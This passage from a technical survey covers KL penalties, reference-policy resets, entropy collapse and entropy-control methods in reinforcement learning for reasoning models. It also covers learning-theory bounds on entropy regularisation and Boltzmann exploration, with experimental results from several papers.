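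*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives evidence for keeping a limit on step KL. In its experiments with small models trained from scratch, the GRPO baseline had a penalty of 0.04 toward the policy that had generated the data. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task. The paper attributes the collapse to training on each batch for several passes, during which the policy can drift away from the data. The result does not bear on a penalty toward a fixed reference, since these models had no earlier version worth staying near.

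### Moving the reference

Some recipes keep the KL penalty but update the reference policy during training. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reasoning runs, replaces the reference with the current policy when progress stalls. This is meant to prevent the penalty from growing until it outweighs the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's recipe makes the same replacement every 400 steps.

If each period between resets reached its optimum, the tilts would accumulate, as they do with a step penalty. After i periods, the policy would be the optimum for the original reference with coefficient β/i. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's published 0.001 would correspond to 0.0001 after ten periods. A coefficient from a recipe with resets is a poor guide to total movement unless the number of resets is also known.

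Ackermann and colleagues' sweeps fit this calculation. For their one-billion-parameter summariser, they searched β values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets every 200 steps, and from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets. A run of 1,500 steps contains 7.5 reset periods, and dividing 0.2 and 0.4 by 7.5 gives 0.027 and 0.053.

If resets only weakened the penalty, lowering β would work just as well. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues compared three methods on summaries of Reddit posts:

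- a fixed β with the starting model as reference;
- a schedule that divides β by i in period i and keeps the starting model as reference;
- a constant β with the reference reset to the current policy at the start of each period.

They labelled the training comparisons with a large "gold" reward model, trained a smaller reward model on them, and judged the policies with the gold model. The schedule did clearly better than a fixed β, and resets did better than the schedule. No fixed β in their sweep matched resets. The main results for four models, as win rates against reference summaries, are as follows:

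| Model | Before training (%) | Fixed β (%) | Resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Another comparison used a β of 0.06 without resets and 0.3 with them, so that the two optimal policies should coincide after five periods. By step 1,200 the trained reward model gave the two policies similar scores, but the gold model scored the policy with resets much higher. The two methods had therefore produced policies that earned similar measured reward in different ways.

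Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the path that training takes. A reset holds the policy near the good region found in the previous period, whereas the scheduled penalty still pulls it toward the starting model instead. They also observed that the gradient jumps after each reset, then shrinks if training continues after the reward has levelled off. As it shrinks, small changes to the parameters matter less and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses, so the next period starts where the reward is more reliable. Longer periods gave better results, as this explanation predicts, but periods of 400 steps required too much computation.

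The schedule and the resets share an optimum under the exact KL penalty, but the experiments used the standard penalty in the loss from Hugging Face's library, whose gradient matches that of KL(π₀‖π). For example, suppose a question has two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the better answer starts at a probability of 0.1, and β is 0.3. With the exact penalty, two periods of either method raise that probability to 0.99. With the penalty in the loss, resets raise it to 0.94 and the schedule to 0.87. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the form of the penalty, although this can't explain why no fixed β did as well.

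The schedule was tested on only one model and one task. The advantage of resets also did not fully carry over to general instructions, where they beat a fixed β by half a point at one model size but trailed it by half a point and 3.6 points at the other two. The evidence for resets is good for a summariser trained against a small reward model, but the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models with checked answers, because its main finding concerns errors in a learned reward.

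### Why a policy without a penalty stays near its start

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the main objection to β = 0. The objective then depends only on expected reward and not on the starting model, so it does not penalise the policy for losing that model's knowledge. If many policies earn the maximum reward, one that keeps all its other abilities scores the same as one that has lost them.

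In practice, the training method affects how far a model moves from the original. Lambert describes RL's Razor, a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find those close to the original model in KL. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

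A policy that always answers a question correctly can be close to the starting model. If the starting model answers correctly with probability p, the closest such policy keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL from the starting model is log(1/p), which is 0.69 nats for p = 0.5 and 3.0 nats for p = 0.05. A policy that always gives one particular written solution may be much further away, with a KL of 46 nats if the starting model gives that solution a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

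Training on the model's own responses favours solutions closer to the starting model, because it can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. Supervised training on someone else's solutions doesn't have this restriction. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy also approaches the solution closest to the starting model. If RL's Razor holds, setting β to zero therefore gives much the same result as using a very small penalty.

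The same work found that, across several kinds of training, the KL between the original and trained models explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, even though the researchers measured it only on prompts from the new task. A laboratory that trains with β = 0 can therefore still use KL as a warning sign of forgetting. The researchers measured KL(π₀‖π), which requires samples from the original model, whereas training logs usually show KL(π‖π₀). The two can differ greatly when the trained policy has stopped producing something that the original often produced.

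Ivison and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After training on terminal tasks without a penalty, their nine-billion-parameter model also improved on competition mathematics, from 72.2% to 93.3% when it could use the terminal. This is evidence against broad damage to reasoning, but mathematics with a terminal is close to what the model was trained on. The result doesn't show whether the model became worse at, for example, conversation or creative writing.

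RL's Razor describes a tendency to stay close to the starting model, but doesn't guarantee it. A longer run or a higher learning rate can take the policy further, and noise can move it between solutions that earn the same reward. Staying close also helps only if the reward is right. In the judge experiment above, the policy started from the same model and trained on its own responses, but without a penalty it still ended at 1.9% accuracy. For a policy that learns from a reliable check over a moderate number of steps, β = 0 is a reasonable default. With a learned reward, the tendency to stay close is too weak to replace the penalty.

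## Controlling entropy when training reasoning models

A model trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting point can stay fairly close to that point and still lose most of its variety. In RLVR, the policy's average entropy per token often falls to near zero early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO. The entropy of its responses started at about 0.37 nats per token and ended at 0.018 in one run. An even choice between two tokens has 0.69 nats, so entropy fell from the equivalent of one such choice in every two tokens to one in every 39.

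Entropy collapse can stall GRPO. If a model gives almost the same response to a prompt every time, the responses in a group all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Why entropy falls

A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of the others. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive when this reduces entropy. For a token with probability p and advantage A, at a position with entropy H, the change in entropy has the opposite sign to

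A × [ p( log p + H ) − B ]

where B is the average of p(log p + H) under the policy. The bracket is usually positive for likely tokens and negative for rare ones. With two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, for example, rewarding the first lowers entropy and rewarding the second raises it. The policy mostly samples likely tokens, so positive advantages mostly lower entropy and negative ones mostly raise it. Jin and colleagues confirmed this by training on only one kind of token. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats without the negative advantages and 0.88 without the positive ones.

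In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the two effects do not cancel in GRPO, even though its advantages average zero within each group. This was because the model they trained consistently gave its correct responses higher probability than its incorrect ones.

The number of gradient steps per batch also affects entropy. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and code. With one step per batch, entropy declined gradually and test scores kept rising. With two or four steps, entropy soon became very small and test scores no longer improved consistently.

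### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

The obvious remedy for falling entropy is to add α times the average token entropy to the objective. He et al. tried five values of α on a partly trained model. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At 0.0005, only five times larger, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. The same happened at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, and it happened sooner as α increased. In another pair of runs with α = 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

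A simplified case suggests why there is so little room between the two failures. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 1 only if every token is right, and each position has one right token in a vocabulary of 150,000. The policy spreads a small error rate evenly over the wrong tokens. At α = 0.001, the reward outweighs the bonus while the error rate is below about 0.4% per token, and training pushes the error rate to practically zero. Above 0.4%, nearly all responses are wrong, so further errors reduce the expected reward only slightly and the bonus drives the policy toward random text. At α = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.17%. In this example, no coefficient holds entropy at a moderate level. In real text, many positions have several acceptable tokens, and there a bonus can add variety without reducing the reward.

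The best strength for the entropy bonus also depends on the difficulty of the problems. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on easy school problems and on hard competition problems. A larger bonus raised test accuracy after training on the hard set and lowered it after training on the easy one. At α = 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly with both training sets.

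### Why soft actor-critic's target does not carry over

Soft actor-critic has the user choose a target entropy instead of α, but its rules for setting the target do not suit text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is log 150,000, or 11.9 nats. The rule for discrete actions, 98% of the maximum, would set the target at 11.7 nats, and the model would produce almost random text. At most positions in a proof or a program, only one or two tokens make sense, so a useful average is a small fraction of a nat, and its exact value depends on how often there is a real choice of token.

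Average entropy also doesn't show where the randomness is. A policy that chooses evenly between two good tokens at a quarter of positions, and is certain elsewhere, has an average entropy of 0.17 nats. A policy that puts 99% of its probability on one good token at every position, and spreads the other 1% over the whole vocabulary, has the same average. However, the second policy has only about a 0.004% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without drawing any from that 1%.

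Soft actor-critic also averages entropy over states, but its critic helps the policy learn to be more random in states where randomness does little harm. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the policy gets a much weaker signal about where to be random.

The same problem arises if a designer imposes entropy through the output activation, the softmax that turns logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a number above 1 flattens the distribution, so a program could keep entropy above a floor without α by choosing the divisor at each position. But if the policy gives the right token 99% and one wrong token 1%, a floor of 0.2 nats raises the wrong token to about 5%. A floor at every position would therefore harm long responses, and the designer would have to apply it to an average or to selected positions.

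A milder version samples training responses with a fixed divisor, called the sampling temperature (a different quantity from α). He and colleagues found that at a sampling temperature of 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps. The model learned faster and improved more at 1.0, although entropy still declined eventually.

### A bonus that switches on below a threshold

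For their Skywork-OR1 models, He and colleagues apply the bonus only when entropy is at or below a target:

α = c if entropy ≤ target, otherwise α = 0

The number c starts at zero. After each step, it rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target of 0.2 nats and falls by 0.005 if entropy is above it.

After one step below the target, α is ten times the 0.0005 that eventually ruined the model in the fixed-coefficient experiment. The rule can use such large values because it removes the bonus as soon as entropy passes 0.2. It sets only a lower limit on entropy and does not reduce entropy that is too high. As printed, the formula lets c become negative during a long period above the target, which would delay the bonus when entropy fell again. The objective requires α to be at least zero, so the code presumably stops c at zero.

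He et al. tested the rule in a run with four gradient steps per batch, where entropy otherwise collapsed. The rule prevented the collapse and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the entropy bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary, and they advise against the rule when training takes many gradient steps per batch.

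The same starting model, trained with one step per batch and no entropy control, reached 69.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 53.3% on the 2025 one. The released Skywork-OR1-7B, trained with the rule, scored 70.2% and 54.6%. The two runs also differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that the rule adds little when entropy wouldn't collapse without it.

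### A target relative to the starting entropy

A target of 0.2 nats is stricter for some models than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that initial entropy varies widely with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. Their method, adaptive entropy regularisation (AER), therefore sets the target to a fraction τ = 0.4 of the entropy measured at the first training step. After each step, α rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 if it is above, but never goes below zero.

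AER also varies the bonus by question. If g is the share of correct responses in a question's group, the question's coefficient is

α × max( 0, ρ − g ) / ρ

With ρ = 0.2, a question that no response solves gets the full α, one with a 10% success rate gets half of it, and one with a success rate of 20% or more gets none.

A group with no correct response gets the full bonus, but its advantages are all zero, so the reward gives no direction. Regularisation terms that act without a reward signal can destabilise training, so He and colleagues discard such groups. But Zhang and colleagues got their best average, 55.8%, with a setting that gives the bonus only to unsolved questions. The two findings may be compatible, since AER adjusts α by the overall entropy and can withdraw the bonus before it destabilises training.

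The tests used four mathematics benchmarks and two Qwen3 base models. AER raised average accuracy from 43.9% with plain GRPO to 51.1% for the four-billion-parameter model, and from 46.0% to 55.4% for the eight-billion one. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 25.7% to 33.0%. An experiment with the eight-billion model separates the parts of the method:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
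|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 46.0 |
| Tuned fixed α | 48.8 |
| Bonus by difficulty, no target | 53.7 |
| Target, same bonus for all questions | 53.5 |
| Both (AER) | 55.4 |

Directing the bonus to hard questions helped as much as holding entropy at a target. The choice of target hardly mattered, with averages between 54.1% and 55.4% for every τ from 0.2 to 1.0 and 53.1% at 1.2. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks, so differences of about a point mean little. The designer still sets τ, ρ and the step size by hand.

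### Proportional-integral control

EntroPIC, a method from Tencent, changes the weights of good and bad responses instead of adding a bonus. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, multiply the loss by 1 + w for tokens with positive advantages and by 1 − w for tokens with negative ones, where

w = K_P e + K_I × (sum of past e)

and e is the current entropy minus the target. If entropy is too low, w is negative and tokens from incorrect responses count for more, which raises entropy. The constants are K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01.

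The method reweights only tokens with a probability above 95%, which partly avoids the problem of stray tokens. When an update lowers the probability of an overconfident token, the softmax redistributes the lost probability among the alternatives, generally favouring those that are already plausible. An entropy bonus favours rare tokens more. Relative to its probability, a token at 10⁻⁸ is pushed up about four times as strongly as a token at 0.01.

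Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control (K_I = 0) is enough if each batch gets one gradient step, but not if it gets several. The later steps use data from an outdated policy, which can make entropy drift even when w is zero. As with the KL controller, a rule that responds only to the current error has to stay off target to cancel a steady drift. Suppose the drift lowers entropy by 0.0005 nats per step, and w = −1 would raise it by 0.01. Entropy then settles where w = −0.05, which is 0.05 nats below the target. EntroPIC's target is 0.1, so entropy would be half what was intended. With an integral term, the accumulated errors supply the −0.05 instead, and entropy returns to the target.

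The proof for one step per batch assumes that entropy has no drift at the target. But entropy dropped significantly after 1,000 steps in the paper's one-step run with plain GRPO, so the integral term is probably useful in both settings.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on mathematics after brief supervised training. Results are averages over six benchmarks. The last column gives the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts.

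| Steps per batch | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GRPO | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| 1 | Skywork's rule | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| 1 | EntroPIC | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| 4 | GRPO | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| 4 | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| 4 | EntroPIC | 54.7 | 73.2 |

Proportional control alone failed to hold entropy at the target but still gave more than half of EntroPIC's accuracy gain with four steps. Reducing the number of steps from four to one, without any entropy control, improved GRPO slightly more than EntroPIC did.

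The target is still chosen by hand, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation. They used 0.1 in these runs and 0.4 for a smaller reasoning model. In a separate sweep, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to 56.0% but increased the share of problems solved at least once from 72.5% to 75.5%, so the right target depends on whether users will take one answer or many. However, a target of 0.1 scored 72.5% on the second measure in the sweep and 77.0% in the main table, a gap larger than the differences between targets.

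### Planned entropy curves

A constant entropy target may be wrong at some stage of training, and two methods from 2026 let the designer plan how entropy changes during training. Chen and colleagues control entropy through PPO's clipping limits, which they make wider for rare tokens and narrower for likely ones. Adjusting the upper limit this way raises entropy, because rare tokens in good responses can gain more probability. The same adjustment to the lower limit lets rare tokens in bad responses lose more probability, which reduces entropy.

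Chen and colleagues propose three entropy curves. In the first, entropy rises and then falls. In the second, it falls, recovers and falls again. Both change the clipping limits on a fixed schedule without measuring entropy, so the actual curve depends on the model and the data. The third uses feedback, switching to the entropy-raising limits when entropy drops to 20% of its initial value, and to the entropy-lowering limits when it exceeds a ceiling that declines from the initial value to the same 20%. They trained two seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and report better results than GRPO and several other entropy controls. The designer has to choose the curve's shape, the 20% threshold and the slopes of the clipping limits.

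Li and colleagues use a simpler mechanism, Entrocraft. It leaves responses with positive advantages out of the update when entropy is below a planned range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is above it. Within the range, it keeps all responses.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% with plain GRPO to 53.5%. Adding it to GSPO, a relative of GRPO, produced a smaller gain, from 47.4% to 49.8%.

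Li and colleagues also compared a constant entropy target of 0.5 nats with target ranges that decline from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. With the constant target, entropy fluctuated sharply after 200,000 training samples and performance dropped. With a linear or cosine decline, the model was still improving at 400,000 samples, and the linear decline did slightly better. They attribute the instability to a shortage of incorrect responses, which every entropy-raising step relies on. If the model solves 90% of its problems, a group of eight responses contains fewer than one incorrect response on average.

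The constant target was much higher than the declining curves' final level, so this comparison doesn't show that a declining curve is better than a constant one. A constant target of 0.2 might have been stable too. The designer now chooses a starting level, a final level, a shape and a width for the range.

### Does higher entropy cause the better results?

Models trained with methods that prevent entropy collapse often score higher, but each method also changes which tokens or responses the model learns from. Those changes could improve results by themselves, with higher entropy as a side effect.

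One argument for a causal role comes from a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted in 2025, which Zhang and colleagues cite:

performance = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each case. According to this formula, a model gains performance by using up entropy and reaches its ceiling when entropy is zero. But accuracy rises and entropy falls in almost any uncontrolled run, so the two would fit such a curve even if neither affected the other. Jin and colleagues used Skywork's rule to hold entropy near its initial 0.37 nats, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose throughout training. Losing entropy is therefore not necessary for improvement.

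Their November 2025 paper also compares 19 ways of training the same model, with final entropies from 0.015 to 0.88 nats. Average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks varied only from 42.2% to 45.7%. The second-best method, at 45.5%, had one of the lowest entropies, 0.017. The rank correlation between final entropy and average accuracy across the 19 results is about −0.06, so entropy is almost unrelated to how often a single answer is right. Its correlation with the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts is about 0.72. Variety helps if a user can check many answers, which also fits the results of EntroPIC's target sweep.

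Four methods finished at almost the same entropy, between 0.19 and 0.21 nats, but their average accuracies were 43.1%, 43.5%, 45.0% and 45.7%. This 2.6-point spread is about three quarters of the range across all 19 methods. The method of controlling entropy seems to matter more for accuracy than the final entropy.

The gains also vary widely between studies. The next table compares each method's average accuracy with that of plain GRPO in the same study. Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on a few tokens that have both high probability and high advantage, appears in three of the studies. The studies use different benchmarks, so only the gains are comparable.

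| Method | Tested by | Plain GRPO (%) | With the method (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Cov | Zhang and colleagues, 4-billion model | 43.9 | 50.1 | 6.2 |
| Clip-Cov | Li and colleagues | 47.2 | 48.2 | 1.0 |
| Clip-Cov | Jin and colleagues | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Skywork's rule, target 0.2 | Jin and colleagues | 45.0 | 43.1 | −1.9 |
| Skywork's rule, target 0.37 | Jin and colleagues | 45.0 | 45.4 | 0.4 |
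| EntroPIC | Yang and colleagues | 55.2 | 58.7 | 3.5 |
| EntroPIC | Li and colleagues | 47.2 | 46.6 | −0.6 |

EntroPIC helped in its developers' experiments but slightly reduced accuracy in a rival group's. Developers may tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives. The measured benefit also depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs took four gradient steps per batch, which speeds up entropy collapse and leaves more room for any remedy to help.

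The best evidence that entropy matters comes from long training runs. Li and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of four methods on AIME 2025 up to 400,000 samples. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain more probability.

| Method | After 100,000 samples (%) | After 400,000 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 15.0 |
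| Entrocraft | 13.1 | 16.2 |

Three methods of keeping entropy up all avoided the plateau that GRPO reached. This is what we would expect if a lack of variety eventually stops learning, and it could explain why shorter experiments find so little effect. However, all three methods also shift learning away from what the policy already favours. Clip-Higher lets rare tokens gain more probability, and the other two leave out some updates that would reinforce likely tokens or responses. That shift could prevent overfitting whatever happens to entropy.

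Yang and colleagues also switched EntroPIC on late in a GRPO run, shortly before entropy collapsed. Training and test scores improved immediately. Because the earlier training was the same, this is closer to a causal test than a comparison of separate runs is. But exploration should improve a model gradually, as it finds new solutions, so an immediate gain may instead come from the change in weights.

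Effects outside mathematics are inconsistent. Among Jin and colleagues' models, all trained only on mathematics, those with higher entropy had much lower accuracy on a coding benchmark (rank correlation −0.89). EntroPIC's small reasoning model, also trained on mathematics, improved from 28.3% to 40.9% on the same benchmark.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to bring entropy to the same level by different methods, and to different levels by the same method. If entropy is the cause, scores should match when entropy does, whatever the method, and should change when one method changes entropy. Jin and colleagues ran a similar test, varying entropy with one method, for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They trained with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and overconfidence fell with each increase. The same kind of test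 for accuracy would be informative, especially if it included negative coefficients, which speed up entropy collapse without changing which responses the model learns from.

A further test could keep Entrocraft's filter but cancel its effect on entropy, for example with a tighter upper clipping limit. If the gain remained, it would have to come from the filter itself. Researchers could also raise entropy only in how solutions are worded, not in which approach they take. This should not help if the benefit comes from exploring new approaches. All these runs would need several seeds and enough training for plain GRPO to reach its plateau, because shorter runs can rank the methods differently. For example, Clip-Higher was 0.3 points behind GRPO on AIME 2025 after 100,000 samples but 4.2 points ahead by 400,000.

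## Criteria from learning theory

When the reward measures exactly what the designer wants, learning theory can bound how much regularisation hurts and, in some settings, how much it helps. Each bound suggests a rule for choosing the coefficient, but some rules require the designer to know more beforehand than others.

### The cost in reward

Let R be a policy's expected return and D its expected discounted KL divergence from the reference. Write π_β for the policy that maximises R − βD, and π_best for the policy with the highest return. Then

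R(π_best) − β D(π_best) ≤ R(π_β) − β D(π_β) ≤ R(π_β)

The first step holds because π_β maximises the regularised objective, and the second because KL divergence is never negative. So the return of π_β is at most β D(π_best) below that of π_best. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives this proof, which works for any nonnegative regulariser.

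For an entropy bonus the reference is uniform. With |A| actions, the divergence from it is at most log |A| per step, so the loss in return is at most

α log |A| / (1 − γ)

With four actions, a discount γ of 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, α can be at most 0.0007. The rule requires only the number of actions, the discount and a tolerance in units of reward. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets α to a quarter of this maximum, which leaves room for the error that remains when training stops.

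For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the bound is β log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the best response. If that response has 500 tokens and the reference assigns it a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, an average of 0.1 nats per token, the bound at β = 0.01 is 0.5, half the range of a reward between 0 and 1. Keeping the bound below 0.01 would require a β below 0.0002. If many responses are equally good, p is their total probability, so the bound at β = 0.01 is only 0.03 for a problem with checkable answers that the reference solves 5% of the time. Using this bound to choose β requires an estimate of p, which is hard to get when the reference almost never produces a best response.

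The loss can come close to the bound. Suppose the reference policy gives the best response with probability e⁻⁵⁰ and nearly always gives a response worth 0.45 less. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy chooses the best response only 0.7% of the time and loses about 0.447. If the usual response were worth 0.6 less, the optimal policy would almost always choose the best one and lose almost nothing.

### How the loss depends on the gap

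Müller and Cayci prove that in any given problem with finitely many states and actions, the loss eventually falls much faster than α. It shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to slower-changing factors. The table shows the loss in a single choice between two actions.

| Gap Δ | Loss at α = 0.1 | Loss at α = 0.01 |
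|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| General bound, α log 2 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

A designer who knew that every gap was at least 0.1 could use α = 0.01 and lose almost nothing. But the gaps depend on the values the learner is trying to find. A designer who doesn't know the gaps has to allow for the worst case, a gap of about 1.3α, where the loss is 0.28α.

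The general bound is useless for continuous actions because a deterministic policy has infinite KL divergence from a uniform one. Near a smooth peak in the action values with curvature k, the best Gaussian policy has variance α/k in each dimension, so it loses about α/2 per dimension at every step, regardless of k. With 17 dimensions, α = 0.05 and a discount of 0.99, the total loss is about 42 units of discounted return. Most of this loss disappears if the agent uses its mean action after training, as in the tests of soft actor-critic.

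### Why such small values are hard to train with

Cen and colleagues analyse the natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of an update by how much the action probabilities change. They assume that the learner can calculate the soft Q-values of its current policy exactly. With step size η and temperature α, the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy grows as 1/(ηα). At η = 0.1 and α = 0.0007, it takes about 14,000 updates to reduce the error by 63%.

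In an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and with η = 0.1, the distance to the regularised optimum in log-probability halves every 7 updates when α = 1 and every 69 when α = 0.1. But the optimum for α = 1 has an expected reward of only 0.80, compared with 0.97 for α = 0.1.

A larger step size can make up for a small α. At the largest step size the theory allows, (1 − γ)/α, the speed of convergence no longer depends on α, and the example with α = 0.0007 needs only about 100 updates for the same reduction. However, each update then sets the policy in proportion to exp(Q/α). In the example, where returns can reach 100, an error of 0.01 in the difference between two Q-values changes the ratio of the two actions' probabilities by a factor of more than a million. If a learner estimated its Q-values from samples, errors in those estimates would mostly determine its policy.

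With exact values, there is little need for regularisation in the long run. Müller and Cayci show that if α is set suitably smaller when more updates are planned, the total error falls exponentially in the square root of the number of updates, whereas the same method without an entropy term has an error that falls exponentially in the number of updates. The lasting benefits of regularisation must therefore come from its effects on noise and exploration.

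### Noisy value estimates

Q-learning estimates the value of each action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best next action. When the estimates are noisy, the action with the highest estimate is often overrated, so the maximum is too high on average. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions and point out that it does most harm when the gap between actions is about as large as the noise. Noise rarely changes which action looks best when the gap is much larger, and choosing the wrong action loses little reward when it is much smaller.

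G-learning replaces the maximum over actions with the soft value under a KL penalty toward a uniform policy. As the coefficient falls from very large to near zero, the soft value rises from a plain average over actions, which is too low, to the maximum, which is too high. Some coefficient in between must therefore make the update unbiased.

For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum of the estimates is then 0.20 too high on average, their plain average is 0.50 too low, and a coefficient of about 0.35 removes the bias. If the standard deviation halves, the unbiased coefficient drops to about 0.04. Calculating this coefficient requires knowing both the noise and the true gap between the actions' values, so Fox and colleagues describe it as something only an oracle could supply.

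In practice the coefficient is 1/(kt) at update t, with k chosen for each task from five preliminary runs. Tying the coefficient to the size of recent prediction errors gave similar results.

| Task | Chosen k | Coefficient after 250,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed cost per step | 10⁻³ | 0.004 |
| Grid, noisy costs | 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 |
| Randomly generated grids, noisier costs | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.08 |
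| Walking beside a cliff | 10⁻⁶ | 4 |

On the two grids with noisy costs, G-learning beat Q-learning and four other methods on bias, value error and the quality of the final policy. The learner tried states and actions at random in these tests, so the gain came from better estimates, not better exploration. On the grids, the chosen coefficient k rose with the noise, as the theory predicts. The cliff task had by far the highest k even though its moves and costs were not random, so a designer could not have set k from the task's noise. The best k also differed by a factor of a thousand between the cliff task and the fixed-cost grid, although the step cost was 1 in both.

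### Why one temperature for all actions explores badly

In a multi-armed bandit, a learner makes the same decision many times and each time sees only the reward of the action it chose. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(estimated mean/α). This is the optimal policy for an entropy bonus if the estimates are right.

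Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) show in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* that no schedule which only lowers α can be close to optimal in general. Let Δ be the difference between the mean rewards of the two actions in a bandit. Even if the learner knew both means exactly, α would have to fall at least as fast as Δ/log t, or the learner would choose the worse action too often. But if α is below 1/(2 log t) from the start, the learner can permanently stop choosing the better action.

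Their counterexample has one action that always pays 0.5 and another that pays 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and otherwise 0. If Δ = 0.1, the better action pays 0 on its first trial in 40% of runs, which makes its estimated mean 0. With α = 0.1/log t, the chance of choosing it at round t is then about t⁻⁵. After trying each action once, the learner in these runs has under a 1% chance of ever trying the better one again, so it almost always loses 0.1 per round on average, indefinitely.

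They also give a schedule that works, which holds α at 1 for a long first phase and then lowers it at the required rate. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first phase lasts about 120,000 rounds, during which the learner chooses almost at random. Setting the length of this phase requires knowing both the gap and the number of rounds.

The underlying problem is that Boltzmann exploration treats an estimate from one trial like an estimate from a thousand. It is equivalent to adding α times a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each estimate and choosing the action with the largest total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace the shared α with C/√n for each action, where n is the number of times the learner has tried it. A rarely tried action therefore keeps a large random term and eventually gets another trial. This version achieves near-optimal regret without requiring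 knowledge of the gap or the number of rounds. However, C must match the noise in the rewards, and the guarantee worsens quickly if C is too small.

*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) also achieves nearly logarithmic regret by keeping the shared temperature and adding phases of purely random choice that lengthen over time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that the negative result does not cover every softmax policy. It attributes the failure to recomputing the policy from average rewards, and proves that adjusting the policy's parameters by gradient steps converges to the best action. PPO, GRPO and soft actor-critic take gradient steps, so the counterexample does not apply to them directly. However, their temperature or KL coefficient also doesn't depend on how often the learner has tried an action.

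### A temperature derived from a regret bound

K-learning calculates α from a bound on regret. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, assumes that the learner starts with a prior distribution over the rewards and updates it as data arrive. In a bandit, the learner follows a Boltzmann policy, but first adds a bonus to each estimated mean:

σ² / ( 2α(n + 1) )

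Here σ is the scale of the uncertainty and n is the number of earlier trials. The expected regret in each round is at most α times the policy's entropy plus the expected bonus. The entropy is at most log A for A actions, and the bonuses shrink as the trials accumulate, so over T rounds with a constant α the regret is at most

αT log A + σ²A(1 + log T) / (2α)

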